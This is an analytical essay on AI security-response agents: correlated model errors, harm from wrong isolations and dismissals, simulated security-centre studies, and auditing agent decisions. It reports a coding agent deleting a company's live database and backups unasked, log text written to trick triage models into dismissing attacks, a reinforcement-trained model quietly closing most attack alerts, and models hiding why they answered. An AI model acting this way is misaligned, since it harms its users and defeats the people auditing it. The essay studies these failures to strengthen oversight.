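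Other models made very different errors in the same AIDA design. Google's Gemma 4 31B caught all 54 attacks but raised 31 false alarms. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B missed 21 attacks, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B missed 49. But the two most accurate versions were nearly interchangeable in this small test.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found the same pattern on a much larger scale. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and harder questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

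The study also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case the models' agreement was correct. But the simulation shows that opinions from additional language models may add little to the first.

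These results are only indirect evidence about response agents. An agent that must either isolate a computer or leave it connected can be wrong in only one way in each case, so two agents that are both wrong always agree. The relevant measure is therefore how often both are wrong, which the 60% figure does not show.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a yes on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models work as a single oracle with some noise.

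The questions had already been settled, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as probably leaked because all three models were extremely confident and right. Without these questions the correlation was 0.78, so they don't explain the result. However, the filter can't detect an answer that only one or two of the models had seen.

The way Spiro measures errors is a bigger problem, because the same outcome enters every model's error. Suppose two programs ignore the questions and pick forecasts uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and half of the questions turn out to be yes. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each program's forecasts have a variance of 1/12. The correlation between the programs' errors is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12), or 0.75, even though their forecasts are independent. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence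 that the models share mistakes. Stronger evidence is that all three overestimated the chance of a yes, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. All three are also well behind current models.

### Hard alerts and shared blind spots

Whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement an analyst would expect if they were independent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that the choice of this baseline can determine the result. The criticism also bears on *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which Garg worked on too.

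Jo and colleagues' main objection to the earlier study is that some questions are harder than others. If two models both answer easy questions correctly and hard ones wrongly, they will agree more often than their average accuracy predicts, even if nothing else connects them. They reanalysed the study's data with a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less often than expected.

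But a question's estimated difficulty depends on which models take the test. If they are all closely related, a blind spot they share looks like a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models no longer seemed to share errors beyond what difficulty explained. The shared errors reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. The researchers also prove that a baseline with enough hidden features of this kind can explain any pattern of agreement.

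The dispute matters less for counting errors than it might seem. Eckhardt and Lee's result requires only differences in difficulty, with no other connection between the runs. In the CONCENTRATED case, two runs on an error-prone alert fail independently once the alert's difficulty is known. An analyst who adjusted for difficulty would therefore find no excess agreement, but 500 organisations could still wrongly isolate a computer on the same day. To estimate how many will be wrong together, the analyst should use the unadjusted agreement.

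Adjusting for difficulty is more useful for choosing a remedy. If an alert is hard for every model, changing vendors won't help, and the agent needs better evidence or a human decision. If the alert only looks hard because the agents share a model or a set of instructions, a different agent may get it right. *Monoculture Robust Learning* makes a similar distinction for models trained on the same data: a new random seed can fix errors caused by randomness in training, but those caused by gaps in the data may require more data.

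A vendor that tests only its own agent can't easily tell whether an alert the agent gets wrong is hard for other agents too. In Tsegai and colleagues' test, Gemma escalated all the attacks that both GPT-4.1 and Qwen missed. But Gemma also raised 31 false alarms, so it may have recognised those attacks or simply been more suspicious of everything.

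## How much harm accumulates before errors are noticed

The argument for response agents can survive the finding that errors share causes. Even if many errors come from one weakness, each may do little harm, and people on the spot may put things right before the harm adds up. Four quantities determine how much it does add up:

total harm = decisions per day × error rate × harm per error × days until correction

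Correction here means finding and removing the cause of the errors, for example by changing the agent's instructions. The hours that a wrongly isolated computer stays disconnected count toward the harm per error.

In the running example, the 1,000 organisations together make about 667 isolation decisions a day, and 1% of these, or 6.7, are wrong. Suppose each wrong isolation wastes four hours of one person's work. If nobody corrects the cause for a year, the agent makes about 2,400 wrong isolations, which waste about 9,700 hours, or less than ten hours per organisation. Now suppose each organisation has 500 computers, and a faulty content update disables a tenth of them for an eight-hour working day. That wastes 400,000 hours, as much as the agent's wrong isolations would in 41 years.

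The result depends heavily on which computers the agent isolates. The security vendor e2e-assure usually lets an agent quarantine a single workstation and notify someone afterwards, but it treats isolating a domain controller, a server that checks logins for a whole organisation, as a different class of action. If isolating one stops 500 people from working for four hours, 2,000 working hours are lost. If only 1 in 500 wrong isolations hits such a server, the average harm doubles to eight hours, and the 41 years fall to about 20. Lost hours also don't measure the loss of trust. The vendor says that after one wrong action against an important production system, the operations team won't trust the agent again.

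### Why simultaneous failures cost more

The formula treats 100 failures on one day the same as 100 failures on 100 different days, but failures on the same day do more harm. Suppose a technician can repair 20 computers a day. If 100 computers fail one at a time, each is out of use for a twentieth of a day, and the organisation loses five computer-days in total. If all 100 fail together, the last one is out of use for five days, and the total loss is about 253 computer-days. This is about 50 times as much, because most of the computers are waiting for repair.

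Simultaneous failures do even more harm when the services could otherwise stand in for each other. Suppose a town has two hospitals, and each loses its computers on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, both hospitals lose their computers on the same day about once in 27 years. If the failures have a common cause and always coincide, this happens three or four times a year. Each hospital fails equally often in both cases, but when the failures coincide, patients can't go to the other hospital instead.

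When errors are spread over time, people have a chance to intervene before most of them happen. If someone finds and fixes the cause of the agent's wrong isolations after a week, the organisations avoid 98% of the errors they would have had that year. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but the file had already reached millions of machines.

An organisation could therefore reasonably prefer an agent that causes more failures in total. In the technician's case, the agent could cause up to 50 times as many failures before the lost working time was equal. That figure excludes the benefit of other hospitals, banks or airlines still running.

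This reasoning holds only if errors are scattered. When a popular program sets off the same harmless alert everywhere, the CONCENTRATED agent wrongly isolates computers at about 500 organisations in one day. In the running example, that is only one computer per organisation, which any repair team can handle. But this is only because the example allows one decision per organisation. A new version of a program normally reaches most of an organisation's computers. If each computer raises the alert and the agent decides on each separately, it may isolate half the office's computers, which would then have to queue for repair again.

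### What a staged rollout can catch

In a staged rollout, a vendor releases a change to a small share of machines and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. If the change would crash 1% of machines, releasing it to 300 machines picked at random has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of causing at least one crash, however large the fleet is. If the vendor stops there, the fault crashes about three of the 500,000 computers in the example instead of 5,000.

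Because one crash could be a coincidence, a vendor might wait for three before stopping the release. It would then need about 630 machines for the same 95% chance of detecting the fault. That is still a tiny share of the fleet, and nobody has to judge whether a crash was correct behavior.

The calculation assumes that the first machines resemble the rest and that the fault appears while the vendor is monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* describes a case from November 2026 in which the second assumption failed. Microsoft 365 users had trouble with Outlook, Teams and Copilot after a network change exposed a defect in a fix that Microsoft had begun to deploy over the summer. Adding more machines to the early stages would probably not have helped, because the network change came later.

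Staging also delays protection. In October 2026, according to IBTimes UK, researchers' AI systems helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used to build websites. The American cybersecurity agency urged organisations to install the fixes or take vulnerable systems offline. These were software patches, not content updates, but a vendor with a new rule against an attack in progress faces a similar choice, because every hour it spends watching the first 300 machines leaves the others without the rule.

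Failures that happen together are easy to notice but can be hard to explain. The Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and Apple also had disruptions in the week of the Microsoft outage, and many people suspected an attack or blamed AI. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* concluded that the failures did not seem to have a single cause, though it acknowledged some facts were still missing.

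### Noticing that an agent has become worse

A vendor can also give a new version of its agent to part of the fleet first. But a rise in wrong isolations is harder to notice than a crash, because the old version makes some too. The vendor has to compare the two versions' error rates, which requires decisions that somebody has labelled right or wrong.

Suppose the old version wrongly isolates a computer in 1% of decisions and the new one in 1.5%. The vendor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good, and wants an 80% chance of noticing the rise. The standard formula for the number of labelled decisions in each group is

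n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.015, the formula gives (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0099 + 0.0148) / 0.000025, or about 7,700 decisions in each group.

If half the fleet runs each version, each group makes 10,000 decisions a month. An organisation that splits its own 20 monthly decisions evenly between the versions gets ten decisions per version.

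| New error rate | Labelled decisions needed per group | Whole fleet, every decision labelled | Whole fleet, 5% labelled | One organisation, every decision labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 7,700 | 23 days | 15 months | 65 years |
| 2% | 2,300 | 7 days | 5 months | 19 years |
| 5% | 280 | 1 day | 17 days | 2 years |

A single organisation could detect a disastrous new version on its own, but not a moderately worse one. A vendor can detect the smaller change if it collects records from all the organisations and pays to have them labelled.

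For ordinary computers, these delays do less harm than their length suggests. By the time the vendor detects a rise to 1.5%, the new version has caused about 39 extra wrong isolations if every decision is labelled, or about 775 if 5% are. At four hours each, even 775 wrong isolations add up to only about 3,100 hours, spread over 500 organisations and 15 months. A rise that is hard to detect is small by definition, so it does serious harm only if individual errors are severe.

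The vendor can also avoid most of the labelling by running both versions on the same alerts and letting only one act. Alerts on which the versions make the same choice don't need checking, because they can't show which version is better. If the versions err independently, they disagree on about 2.5% of alerts, so a comparison on 7,700 alerts takes about 190 labels. If the new version makes all the old one's mistakes plus some of its own, about eight disagreements are enough for the comparison, and the whole fleet would produce them in two or three days.

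As with any comparison of two agents, errors that both versions share stay hidden.

Users' reports of wrong isolations cost the vendor nothing, but a report may stop with the local technician, who reconnects the computer and closes the ticket. That ends the harm to one user but leaves the cause in place for everyone else. The premise that people on the spot correct small errors therefore holds for wrong isolations, but the last term in the formula depends on whether the reports reach the vendor and whether the vendor looks at them together.

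### Errors that nobody reports

To find a wrong dismissal, someone has to recheck the closed alerts, nearly all of which will be harmless. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a paper on false alarms in detection rules, cites a study of a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them corresponded to true attacks. Another 27% came from attempts that did not lead to a compromise, and 49% were correct matches on activity that had a business reason.

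If 0.01% of 24,000 daily alerts are about true attacks, there are 2.4 such alerts a day. An agent that dismisses 3.1% of them, the rate Tsegai and colleagues measured for AIDA, makes about 27 wrong dismissals a year. An analyst who checks 100 randomly chosen closed alerts a day sees about 1 in 240, and will take nine years on average to find a wrong dismissal. If the agent instead misses 40% of true attacks, as the best of the simpler agents they tested did, the average wait is still eight months. The analyst can do better by concentrating on alerts about important servers, where a wrong dismissal would do the most harm, but this leaves the rest unchecked.

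Detecting a change in the rate is harder still. Suppose a new version dismisses 6% of true attacks and the old one dismissed 3%. By the same formula, comparing them requires about 750 labelled attacks for each version. If one alert in 10,000 is an attack, a reviewer sampling at random would have to read about 7.5 million alerts per version.

The remaining way to discover a wrong dismissal is through its consequences. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach, taken from IBM's 2025 report. If an agent's weakness is discovered only through a breach, the agent may keep dismissing similar alerts for much of that time.

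An organisation can stage harmless imitations of attacks and check whether the agent raises the alarm, instead of waiting for real ones. It can produce as many labelled attacks this way as it wants. This is probably the best available solution, but it covers only the kinds of attack that somebody has thought of imitating.

Evaluations on real alerts have the same problem. *REFINE*, written mostly by Baidu researchers, tested an agent on alerts from one large company's operations centre. It tuned the agent's instructions on 100 alerts of each of four kinds until the agent caught every threat, then tested it on 150 later alerts of each kind. The agent again caught every threat in three of the four groups, but in the fourth, suspicious processes on computers, it caught an average of 81% of 60 threats over three runs. The three perfect results are for 66, 19 and 5 threats, and an agent that misses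 45% of threats would still catch all five about one time in twenty.

The labels in that study were the analysts' routine decisions to dismiss or escalate alerts. If an analyst had dismissed an alert about a real attack and nobody had found out, an agent that also dismissed it would have been scored as correct, so the agent's measured misses include only its disagreements with the analysts. After deployment, *REFINE* relies on sampled checks of closed alerts and retunes the agent whenever a check finds a missed threat. The paper acknowledges that this detects a failure only after it has happened.

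Fixed rules can hide attacks just as quietly. When a rule produces too many false alarms, engineers often add an exclusion, which tells it to ignore a certain program or account. *The Exclusion Ratchet* contrasts this with triage, which handles a rule's alerts without changing the rule. An exclusion changes the rule permanently, and the paper reports that exclusions accumulate and persist. If an exclusion is too broad, it can cover an attack, and there will be no alert for anyone to check. But engineers can read the list of exclusions and ask what each is for, while an agent's tendency to dismiss a certain kind of alert isn't written down anywhere.

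### A simulated security centre

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) measured wrong dismissals by following each attack from the first log entry to the analyst. The study is a single-author preprint that tests an architecture from Canale's own design essay, nearly all of it in simulation. The simulated company has 200 employees and systems modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. Canale injected 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembles them, such as an engineer using emergency access during a real incident.

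Ordinary detection software reads the logs and combines weak signals about the same person or machine into alerts. A language model then reads each alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and some background, such as the person's role and usual hours. If the model answers "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7, the alert is closed before an analyst sees it.

Canale distinguishes closing an alert from losing an attack, because an attack often sets off several alerts and analysts can still find it if one stays open. In the main experiment, the detection software found 39 of 73 attacks. The table gives the number of those 39 that had no open alerts left after triage.

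| Triage | Detected attacks lost | False positives a day |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 of 39 | 32.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 17 of 39 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, allowed to close only low-risk alerts with high confidence | 11 of 39 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 4 | 12 of 39 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4, with rare and severe signals sent straight to analysts | 9 of 39 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 4 as an agent with search tools | 9 of 39 | 9.3 |

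The models removed about 90% of the false positives, but they also removed 31% to 44% of the detected attacks, and an analyst would have no way of noticing that those attacks were missing. No answer cited an event that wasn't in the alert, so invented evidence does not explain the losses. When Canale repeated a triage run at temperature zero, all 169 verdicts were the same, so rerunning the model would not have exposed the lost attacks. He also found that an attacker who can write text into the logs and watch the verdicts can get more attacks dismissed, mostly by writing plausible explanations and seldom by giving the model direct commands.

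Another of his experiments shows how a vendor could make an agent worse and think it had improved. Canale trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on labelled alerts and tested it on 83 alerts about types of attack that the training had left out. It wrongly closed 36% of them. He then added reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a reward for each answer. In the run with the largest change, the model closed 99% of the false positives, up from 89%, but it also closed 86% of the unseen attack alerts. In five other runs with varied training, it closed between 43% and 71% of the attack alerts. Someone who measured only how the model handled false positives would have seen progress in every run. Canale suggests that the reward may be the cause, because it favoured closing an alert whenever the chance of an attack was below 40%, but when he tried to confirm this by raising the penalty,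 the results were mixed.

The losses were much smaller when a fixed policy was applied before the model. In this version, the policy sends rare and severe signals straight to analysts, along with every alert that has a risk score of at least 0.9. The model handles only the remaining alerts and can close one only if its confidence is at least 0.9. The detection software in this version is also better because it passes risk along the links between people, machines and accounts.

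Over three simulated worlds of two days each, this software found 127 of 209 attacks. Analysts would have received 102 of them whatever the model decided, so its decisions could affect only the other 25. With Gemini 4, all 25 still reached analysts, and false positives fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of attacks, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open.

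Losing none of 25 attacks is compatible with a general loss rate of up to 11%. When Canale generated three more worlds after settling the design, Gemini 4 lost four attacks. He concludes that the earlier result of no losses reflected the first three worlds rather than the system. The choice of model also mattered, as versions of the small trained model lost between 0 and 15 of the original 25 attacks.

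In this simulation, the deterministic part of the system, which runs before the language model, missed far more attacks than the model did, and just as silently. The system found 113 of 128 attacks (88%) of the types Canale had in view when he tuned the rules, but only 14 of 81 (17%) of the types he wrote afterwards. The model did not change either number.

Canale also simulated the triage model acting on its verdicts without the policy. The model isolated whatever it classified as malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8, closed what it classified as benign, and left the rest to a person. He compared this with having a person review every alert.

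| | Automatic containment | A person reviews every alert |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 17 | 32 |
| Median time to contain | 8.9 minutes | 28.7 minutes |
| Reviews a day | 6 | 76 |

Two of the agent's 16 actions a day hit harmless activity, a wrong isolation rate of 12.5%. With a stricter setting, 1.3 of 14 actions a day did, or about 9%. At 12.5%, the agent in the running example would make 2,500 wrong isolations a month instead of 200. The real rate is probably lower, because Canale filled the simulation with harmless activity designed to look suspicious.

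The formula helps weigh speed against missed attacks. Suppose harm grows steadily for as long as an attack continues, the 17 attacks are among the 32, and the medians are close to the averages. Automatic containment then saves about 20 minutes on each of 17 attacks, or 340 minutes. The other 15 attacks continue. If they are contained, on average, more than about 23 minutes later than the reviewer would have contained them, the agent does more harm than it prevents. Attacks can do damage much faster in their first minutes, which would make speed matter more, but an attack with no open alert is unlikely to be noticed within the hour.

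These rates should not be applied to a real company. The two-day worlds contain about 49 attacks a day for 200 employees, far more than any real organisation faces, and every system keeps complete logs. On real login records from the Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's software found the test attackers only once within 100 false positives a day. The simulation is more useful for showing where attacks are missed than for estimating how many are.

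### Reports from production

There is very little public evidence about how often response agents make mistakes in real use. A limited search of the web and the news for 2025 and 2026 found no documented case in which one wrongly isolated a computer, blocked a service or dismissed a real attack. Such cases may well exist without being reported, because a vendor has no reason to announce that its agent cut off one laptop, and a company that loses data to a dismissed attack may never learn that an agent closed the alert. People on both sides of the argument would expect this lack of reports, some because they think the errors are small and others because they think nobody connects them, so it doesn't show which side is right.

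The closest documented case concerns a coding agent. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* reports that the founder of PocketOS, a car-rental software company, was using the Cursor coding agent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for routine work in a test environment. By his account, the agent encountered a mismatched credential, tried to fix the problem on its own, and deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds with one command to Railway, the hosting company.

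Only one company lost its data, and its founder noticed by the next day, but the loss was still a disaster for that company until Railway recovered the data. Railway's API had carried out deletions immediately, while its website gave customers 48 hours to undo them. Railway has since added the same 48-hour window to the API. This greatly reduces the harm from a wrong command, though the agent is no less likely to send one.

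CrowdStrike says its triage agent agrees with the company's analysts over 98% of the time, but that figure combines wrong dismissals and false alarms. In the operations centre where 0.01% of alerts were real attacks, an agent that dismissed every alert would agree with a perfect analyst 99.99% of the time. Real attacks may make up a much larger share of CrowdStrike's alerts, but a customer who doesn't know that share can't work out how many attacks the agent misses.

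Wei and colleagues, several of whom work for the security vendor Fluency Security, tested their system on records of investigations from customers' live environments. Its false-positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. They list the share of alerts needing action that the system dismissed among their measures, but don't report it. It can be calculated from their F1 scores, which fall as false alarms or wrong dismissals increase. For every 100 alerts that the system correctly escalated, an F1 score of 0.78 on alerts needing action implies about 56 errors in total, and a score of 0.86 on the other alerts then implies about 173 correct dismissals. Given the false-positive rate of 14.2%, about 29 of the errors were false alarms, which leaves about 28 wrong dismissals for every 100 correct escalations.

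If all the scores describe the same test alerts, the system dismissed about 22% of the alerts that needed action (28 of every 128). The paper's definition of its false-positive rate is ambiguous, but the other reading gives almost the same result. Many of those alerts may have concerned minor matters, such as a change to somebody's login details, so 22% isn't the rate of missed breaches. It is still higher than the paper's main result of 14.2%, and it measures the kind of error that users don't report.

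## Reproducing and auditing one decision

Suppose a response agent isolates a law firm's computer because it mistakes the nightly backup for data theft. Someone reconnects the computer the next morning. An investigator then has to find out why the agent isolated it and whether the agent would do so again.

If a content rule had caused the isolation, the investigator would need the rule file, the version of the security software, the event that triggered the rule and the customer's settings. A test machine with all of these should give the same result. The CrowdStrike crash of 2024 also depended on stray values in memory, but the crash dumps preserved those.

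An agent's decision depends on much more:

| What the investigator needs | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | The provider may have changed the model since May |
| Instructions and tool descriptions | The vendor may have reworded them |
| Every search and its results, in order | The agent may never have looked up the backup schedule, and each result may have influenced the next search |
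| Settings sent with each request | A higher temperature makes an unlikely decision more likely |
| Stored memory | An analyst may have taught the agent to distrust administrator logins at night |
| The model's raw output and the action that followed | The software may have misread the output |

Misread output can be hard to detect afterwards. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 recorded runs of agents that handled simulated compliance alerts and data problems. Ordinary code extracted each decision from the model's output. If it found no valid decision, it filled in the last option on the list, which for data problems was "quarantine". The records don't show when this happened, so an investigator couldn't tell whether a recorded "quarantine" was the model's decision or the code's default.

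Khatchadourian found other faults in the logs. For Anthropic's models, the logs listed a temperature of zero although the software had sent no temperature. When decisions on a case varied between runs, the software rewrote the log and left the tool results empty, so evidence was missing from the cases that most needed explaining. Published descriptions can also be unreliable. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives its system's temperature as 0.7 in one paragraph and as 0 in the next.

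### Reading, replaying and changing the evidence

An investigator who has a good record of a decision can read the record, replay the decision from the stored evidence, or replay it with one piece of that evidence changed.

Reading the record of a decision shows what the agent received and did. It might show that the law firm's agent searched for logins and file transfers but not for scheduled backups, which would suggest a repair. Reading the records of many decisions can also reveal habits. Tsegai and colleagues found that their agents ran about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, but four of the five retrieved fewer records when they dismissed an alert. However, reading a single record can't show whether the agent would make the same decision again or which facts influenced it. For example, the law firm's agent might have isolated the computer even if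 it had seen the backup schedule.

The investigator replays the decision by giving the model the same stored evidence. Any difference in the result must come from the model, its settings or the servers. Repeating this many times shows how likely the error was.

If an investigator runs the agent again on live systems, a new result may come from changed data instead of the agent, as Khatchadourian points out. A search of "the last 24 hours" covers different hours the next day. Delayed logs may have arrived, and the system may have deleted old ones. The isolated computer made no further backups, and an analyst may have added a note that the alert was a false alarm. Any of these changes could lead the agent to the right decision, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that the fault was gone.

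Stored evidence may also be incomplete, because the model may ask for a search during the replay that it didn't make the first time. The investigator can stop the replay at that point or repeat only the final decision, using the evidence the agent had already collected. In the workflow that Eilertsen and colleagues built, repeating the final decision would mean repeating the third call to the model, which reads a summary and returns a verdict. This tests how the model judges the evidence, but not whether it would have gathered different evidence on another run.

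The investigator also has to decide what counts as the same result. In Khatchadourian's data-problem task, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one called the tool that escalates the problem to a person. Conversely, on three compliance cases, another model used the same sequence of tools every time but reached different decisions.

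To find what caused a decision, the investigator has to change the input and replay it. Suppose the agent isolates the law firm's computer in half of the replays with the original evidence, but in only a tenth after the investigator adds the backup schedule. The missing schedule was then at least part of the cause. By the formula used earlier to compare two versions of an agent, detecting a drop this large takes about 17 replays with the schedule and 17 without. Detecting a drop from 50% to 40% would take about 385 of each. Because any added text might affect the decision, the investigator should also test an irrelevant addition, such as a printer's maintenance schedule.

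*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses a related method to find the step where a run went wrong. The program returns to one step, has the model decide again, runs the rest of the task and repeats this many times. But starting from an early step also repeats all the later decisions, so an early step can look important when it isn't. Shah therefore looks for the last step where a new decision still changes the outcome.

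Suppose the law firm's agent chose its searches, wrote a summary that described the backup as "bulk copying by an unknown process", and then decided to isolate the computer. Rerunning the agent from either the search step or the summary step prevents the isolation half the time, but rerunning only the final decision never does. The run therefore went wrong at the summary, although an investigator might have blamed the step that issued the command.

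Having another language model read the record and name the faulty step would use fewer resources, but the best accuracy at this was only about 14% in a benchmark Shah cites. Shah's method found the right step in small artificial examples with a known cause, but its accuracy on real agents is still unknown.

### How many replays are enough

An error that has a one-half chance of occurring in each replay will appear at least once in five replays 97% of the time (1 − 0.5^5). Rarer errors take many more replays to find:

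| Chance of the error in each replay | Chance that one replay is clean | Chance of seeing the error in five replays | Replays needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 10% | 90% | 41% | 29 |
| 2% | 98% | 10% | 149 |

The same numbers apply after a repair. If 149 replays produce no error, the investigator can be 95% confident that the error rate on this alert is now below 2%. One clean replay is weak evidence that the repair worked, because an agent with a 2% error rate would pass it 98% of the time without any repair. At the 11 cents and 13 seconds that AIDA needs per alert, 149 replays would cost about $16 and take about half an hour, so stopping at one is hard to justify.

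A few matching replays can also make an agent look more consistent than it is. In an example from Khatchadourian, an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three replays will all agree 73% of the time, but eight will all agree only 43% of the time.

Replays can help the investigator identify the kind of error. If the CONCENTRATED agent from the running example wrongly isolates a computer, the alert must belong to an error-prone type, so the error will recur in about half of the replays. With the EVEN agent, it will recur in only 1%. If five replays are all correct, the CONCENTRATED agent is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce that result only 3% of the time. In that case, there may be nothing special about this alert, and a repair aimed at backups wouldn't prevent the agent's other errors.

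If the model has a working deterministic mode, one replay is enough to reproduce the decision, and one clean replay shows that the repair works for that exact context. With or without such a mode, the investigator should also test alerts about other backup programs.

### The agent's explanation as evidence

When a content rule triggers an isolation, the record can show which rule matched which event. This fully explains why the software acted, but it may not help an analyst decide whether the activity was harmless. A language-model agent can also describe what the account normally does, which files it copied and why the combination looked suspicious. Tsegai and colleagues say they use language models in triage because an analyst can inspect these reasons and override the decision.

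Some of the explanation is easy to check. If the agent wrote that an account copied 40,000 files at 2 a.m., the logs will show whether it did. Checking whether the agent isolated the computer for that reason is much harder.

Zhao and colleagues trained a triage system to write three to five short reasons before it graded an alert's risk, and they call the result auditable. The reasons seem to improve accuracy, because the full system graded 94.2% of alerts correctly, compared with 89.1% for a version trained without them. But this gain doesn't show that the written reasons determined a particular grade.

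Asking an agent afterwards why it made a decision is a poor way to find out. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted sentences into the reasoning that three open-weight models write before they answer. When asked for the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, the models almost always included Einstein, but they usually left him out after the researchers inserted a thought about avoiding him. The researchers then asked the models why they had left him out. When the inserted thought gave a hateful reason, only 1% to 18% of the explanations disclosed it, depending on the model. The rest gave unrelated reasons, such as covering a variety of fields. When the inserted reason sounded plausible, 14% to 71% of the explanations disclosed it.

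These rates may be somewhat too low, because the paper is unclear about whether the researchers also asked the question when a model had included Einstein anyway. If they did, DeepSeek-R1's rate with plausible reasons could be as high as 63% instead of 35%, but the rates for hateful reasons would all stay below 20%. The experiment also used artificial inserted thoughts and questions about lists, not security decisions. Still, an investigator who asks an agent why it isolated a computer is doing much the same thing as these researchers, and shouldn't treat the answer as evidence of the cause.

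The reasoning a model writes before it decides is often more informative than its final explanation. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Keyword searches are crude, and Young notes that different ways of classifying the same texts can move the overall rate by 12.9 percentage points, but the gap between reasoning and answers is much larger. A record that keeps only the final explanation may therefore leave out the most useful text. For closed models, the final explanation may be all an investigator can get. Hao and colleagues excluded these models from their study because the providers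 don't make the reasoning public.

Even with the full reasoning, it can be hard to tell which steps affected the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, reran models from each step of their reasoning on maths problems to measure how each step changed the chance of reaching the same answer. In one solution, a sentence about a possible error in a point's coordinates raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. A similar sentence about a possible error in the problem setup had no effect.

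Language models that judged the importance of steps from the text alone did better than a simple baseline, but far worse than the data allowed. A judge trained for the task did reasonably well on reasoning that led to wrong answers, which is encouraging because an investigator usually starts from a wrong decision. However, the models studied were small.

An explanation can also contradict the decision it is supposed to support. In a poker experiment in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), agents wrote down their estimated odds, the rule they were applying and their decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always carried out the decision it had written. But in about a third of its errors that Wang could analyse, the decision contradicted the rule it had just written, nearly always because it bet too cautiously. The share was 8% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. A response agent could also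 write its facts, rule and decision in separate fields, so that a program could find contradictions without knowing the right answer.

There is also a case for taking a model's explanations seriously. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that they help people predict what the model will do, and proposes testing whether an observer predicts its answers to similar questions better after reading the explanation. *Position* (2026) describes a more direct test, which is to change the factor given as decisive in the explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that one run isn't definitive, because both the answer and the explanation can vary between runs on the same input.

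Suppose the law firm's agent wrote that it isolated the computer because the copying took place at 2 a.m. The investigator can change the time to 2 p.m. in a copy of the stored evidence and replay the decision about 17 times with each version. If the agent isolates the computer equally often in both, the hour was probably not the main cause. The agent's explanation is therefore most useful for choosing which details to change in replays.

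### Recording and replay tools

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that saves an agent's model calls, tool calls and other activity as a folder of files. An organisation can sign and timestamp the folder so that an auditor can detect later changes. A valid signature doesn't prove that the record is complete, because the agent normally keeps working if the recorder fails. The organisation has to check a separate file for signs of lost events.

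NovaFabric can replay a run by supplying the stored model answers and tool results to the agent's program. By default, the replay stops if the program requests something that isn't in the record. This helps check the code around the model, but it can't show how likely the model was to make an error, because the model doesn't run again. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that hosted models change over time and calls running the same prompt a month later "a new experiment".

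*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) lets engineers choose which parts of a run to take from the record and which to run again with new code. In one example, an agent sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, when the request was for about $1,000. The test sends the model's recorded order to a repaired trading tool, which should refuse it. In all six such incidents, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code.

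Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools to check whether the tests would detect them. The tests caught 51, including every change that let the recorded unsafe action through. Another 110 could not be detected with these recordings, because each recording contained only one input. A recorded incident can become a lasting test, but only for that input. The six incidents also used simulated models. If a repair changes the agent's instructions, the investigator has to run the real model again and go back to counting replays.

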